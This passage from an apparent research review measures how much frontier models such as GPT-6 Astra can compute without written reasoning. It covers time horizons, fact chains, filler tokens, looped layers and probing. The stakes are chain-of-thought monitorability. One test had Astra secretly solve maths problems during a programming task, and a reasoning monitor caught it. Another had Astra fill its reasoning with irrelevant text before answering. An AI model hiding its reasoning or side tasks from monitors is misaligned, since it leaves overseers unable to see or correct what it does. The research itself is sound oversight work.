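- Before a low score can count as evidence, the probe has to train successfully and detect a planted signal of the same strength on every task. It should also work at a position where the answer is known to be present, such as just before the model writes it.
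- The test should include responses with wrong answers, which reveal whether the probe follows the model's final answer or the correct one.
- A claim about decisions also needs an intervention, such as steering, that has first worked in a case where the researchers know what it should do. The intervention should change the final answer, and not just the next candidate that the model mentions.

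## How much recent models can work out without writing

Whether a question needs written reasoning depends on the model. The models that Sprague and colleagues tested in 2024 did about as well as guessing on GPQA. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got 89% of GPQA-Diamond questions right without writing any reasoning.

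### Measuring unwritten work in human minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) extended earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The researchers used 43 sets of questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and AI safety. They restricted the output so that the models had to answer without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"), meaning without first reasoning in writing.

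Their main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time. The human times assume a calculator, paper and pencil. Some come from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The horizon comes from fitting a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^s},$$

where $p$ is the success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $s$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 3 minutes and $s=1$, for example, a model would get 75% of one-minute tasks right and 25% of nine-minute tasks.

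GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Doubling times for separate subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days.

As a check, Ward and colleagues replaced human time with the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve the question in eight attempts. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about 1,500 tokens, and such horizons doubled every 437 days. Horizons with written reasoning have grown about twice as fast on software tasks. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

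Neither scale measures how many steps have to happen in sequence. A person may spend three minutes on a dozen small calculations that don't depend on each other, and a model can do those in parallel in one pass. Some of the question sets also test recall, where a long human solving time is weak evidence of how much a model has to compute.

### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI offers no setting to turn off Astra's reasoning, so outside researchers told the model to answer at once and checked that the software reported zero reasoning tokens. In a follow-up to the work by Ward and colleagues, Astra answered 37 of the question sets this way. The table shows its accuracy without reasoning on some of them, in percent.

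| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| GSM1k (school word problems) | 84 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only a fifth of the problems in GSM8K, the benchmark that GSM1k imitates. Astra can now answer almost all school word problems without reasoning, but it still can't solve most Sudoku and KenKen puzzles that way.

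Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, so its overall horizon is hard to estimate. The fitted curve for questions with short answers is almost flat, with $s$ at about 0.28, so making a task 100 times longer lowers the success rate only from 50% to 22%. The curve crosses 50% at 2.5 hours, but the data don't give a useful upper limit for that figure.

To get a usable estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary question sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. A commenter objected that nothing in the data justified assuming total failure, and that Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take 2 to 4 hours. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail longer ones of the same kind. The estimate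 depends heavily on the imaginary sets, since the median rises to 1.6 hours if only a single set of 32-hour tasks is added.

The UK AI Security Institute made a separate estimate using only competition mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. At face value, this is a nearly ninefold increase, which would have taken more than three years at the rate Ward and colleagues measured. Their median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028.

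Horizons vary widely between tasks. The researchers could estimate a separate horizon for 16 of the 37 sets. These ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on detecting sabotage from an AI agent's actions, and half were under three minutes. Astra's 80% horizon on questions with short answers was 1 to 1.5 minutes, with or without the imaginary sets.

### Chains of facts

Questions that require combining several facts in sequence come closer to measuring serial depth. Subramani wrote 24 such prompts, most of them new, and gave each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, telling them to give the final answer as the first token.

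One group of prompts asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The prompt identifies the inventor by an airport named after them. In the shortest version, the prompt gives the airport as the one serving Belgrade. In the longer versions, the model has to work out the city first, for example from its description as the capital furthest down the Danube.

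| The question starts from | Steps | Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

These chains end with the same facts, so the falling accuracy is good evidence that the extra steps make the question harder. But each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, and another question with the same number of steps could give a very different result. The 20% for the longest chain is only four correct answers, and guessing can succeed fairly often because most surnames have between four and nine letters.

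Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. A person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. This is hard to reconcile with a half-hour horizon if the time a person takes reflects how many steps must happen one after another, but not if much of the work in the longer tasks can happen in parallel.

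A correct answer does not prove that the model took every step. The model might link the Danube directly with the airport because the two often occur in the same texts. To rule out such shortcuts, Balesni, Korbak and Evans, in *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, trained models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, which shows that models can do two steps internally. The failure with two invented facts may be partly an artefact of the training, since facts learned in a short extra round may be harder to combine than facts that appear many times in ordinary text.

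Subramani's questions are new, so Astra cannot have memorised them whole, but the facts in them are real and partial shortcuts remain possible.

### Chained calculations

*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test like the chained sums of Kudo and colleagues, but with much longer chains. Each prompt gives starting values for up to four variables, then a list of updates such as "b = b - d" and "d = a + 1". The model must output only the final value of a specified variable.

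Astra could handle chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4. By these figures, Sol could handle chains less than twice as long as GPT-4 could.

Some of this improvement came from shortcuts. On long chains with a single variable, Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. Two stricter versions of the test removed this clue, one by using only swaps and the other by using only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. Every model did worse on these, but Astra could still solve chains about three times as long as any other model tested could.

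This test compares only OpenAI models, because Anthropic's software blocked the same requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 as possible attempts at reverse engineering. Newer models have also appeared since September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, is dated 17 November.

### Filler and repeated problems

Meaningless extra text helps Astra on some tasks. The follow-up researchers added the numbers from 1 up to some limit after the question, so that Astra processed them before answering. On competition mathematics, Astra's accuracy was 77% without the added numbers. It rose by 2 points with numbers up to 10, by 9.5 points with numbers up to 100 and by 12.4 points with numbers up to 500. Extending the numbers to 1,000 gave no further improvement.

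Filler such as counting can raise or lower accuracy. Counting to 500 added 3.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, but counting to 10 lowered accuracy by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

Filler had already improved Claude Opus 4.5's performance on competition problems, and repeating the problem several times had helped about as much. Unlike filler, repetition lets a model process the problem again with the whole first copy available.

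As with Gemini's gains on factual questions, the extra text gives an ordinary transformer more computation but no more layers. Some of these mathematics problems seem to have needed only that extra computation.

### Do looped layers explain the jump?

Subramani suspects that Astra does better on chains of facts because it runs some of its layers more than once. A looped transformer feeds the hidden states from a group of layers back through the same group. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs all 22 of its layers twice for each token, so each token passes through 44 layers with only 22 sets of weights.

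An ordinary model cannot reuse a layer within one pass. Suppose it stores airport names in layers 5 to 10 but does not identify the city the question refers to until layer 12. A second round through the layers would let it look up the airport. The hidden state also carries far more information into that round than a single written token could.

Research on looped models, which run the same layers several times, supports part of this account. Raschka reports that *Beyond Parameters* (2025) found that reusing layers barely changed how much information a model stored but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics. In another model, with 3.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag's text-completion questions levelled off after about eight rounds through the repeated layers, while accuracy on GSM8K's math word problems benefited from more rounds. If these results hold for larger models,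 looping should help far more with combining facts and calculating than with storing facts.

It is less certain that Astra has looped layers at all. The Information, a technology publication, reported shortly before the model's release that it does. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*), which implies that the model has some looping. Raschka considers looping highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

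Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that this would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. In He and colleagues' small models, doubling the layers nearly quadrupled what one pass could do. If large general models scale similarly, a modest increase in depth could account for much of Astra's threefold lead on the stricter calculation tests. Raschka attributes Astra's overall performance mainly to better training methods and data.

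*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* proposes a more radical explanation. To avoid repeating work, a model uses a KV cache to store some of the numbers it computed at earlier tokens. In one published looped design, later rounds of the loop overwrite earlier rounds' results in the cache to save memory. The first round at a new token can then read results from a late round at the previous token, so information gets from the top of the loop back to the bottom without passing through a written word. The longest unwritten computation would therefore grow with the length of the text, even if the text were only filler.

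If Astra worked like this, counting to 500 would give it more depth as well as more positions. But OpenAI has not described Astra's cache or said whether its depth figure applies to one token or a whole response. Astra's design is not public, so both this explanation and Subramani's are conjectures.

### What probes might find in these models

The probing experiments used open models, most of which had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The largest were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Probe accuracy on MMLU was higher for larger versions of R1, so the answers to harder questions may also be readable earlier in today's strongest models. The Astra tests cannot confirm this, because they measure only the model's answers and nobody outside OpenAI has access to its hidden states.

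They do remove one obstacle, the frequent disagreement between direct and final answers that comes with a large gain from reasoning. When both kinds of answer are usually correct, they must usually agree, since two answers can differ only if at least one is wrong:

$$\text{agreement} \ge a_{\text{direct}} + a_{\text{reasoned}} - 1.$$

Astra gets 97% of GSM1k problems right without reasoning. If it does at least as well with reasoning, its answers with and without reasoning agree on at least 94% of the problems. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the two answers could agree on at most 32% of problems.

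A probe could still fail on those problems if Astra delays the calculation whenever it is going to write out its reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B seemed to do this with two-step sums. Astra may do it less often, because it writes less. In OpenAI's tests, its chains of thought were shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and more often empty or nearly empty. When the chain is empty, the model has to answer straight after the question.

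In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told not to reason about the question. It filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. Nothing in the description could have led to the name. But Astra could have retrieved the name at any point while writing about the desk, so the example does not show that a probe would have found it at the end of the question.

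Longer problems still need written work. OpenAI asked Astra to work on a programming task while secretly solving mathematics problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Whenever Astra solved one, a monitor that could read its reasoning and actions detected the mathematics.

Researchers could study this directly with open looped models. The 3.5-billion-parameter model lets its user choose the number of rounds, so they could give it the same chained sums with 8, 32 and 64 rounds and train separate probes for each setting at the last token before the reasoning. If adding rounds made C readable first, then B, then A, the earlier failures would have been due to a lack of depth. If more rounds improved the model's direct answers but the values stayed unreadable when it was going to reason first, the model would be able to do the calculation without writing but would be leaving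 it until the reasoning.
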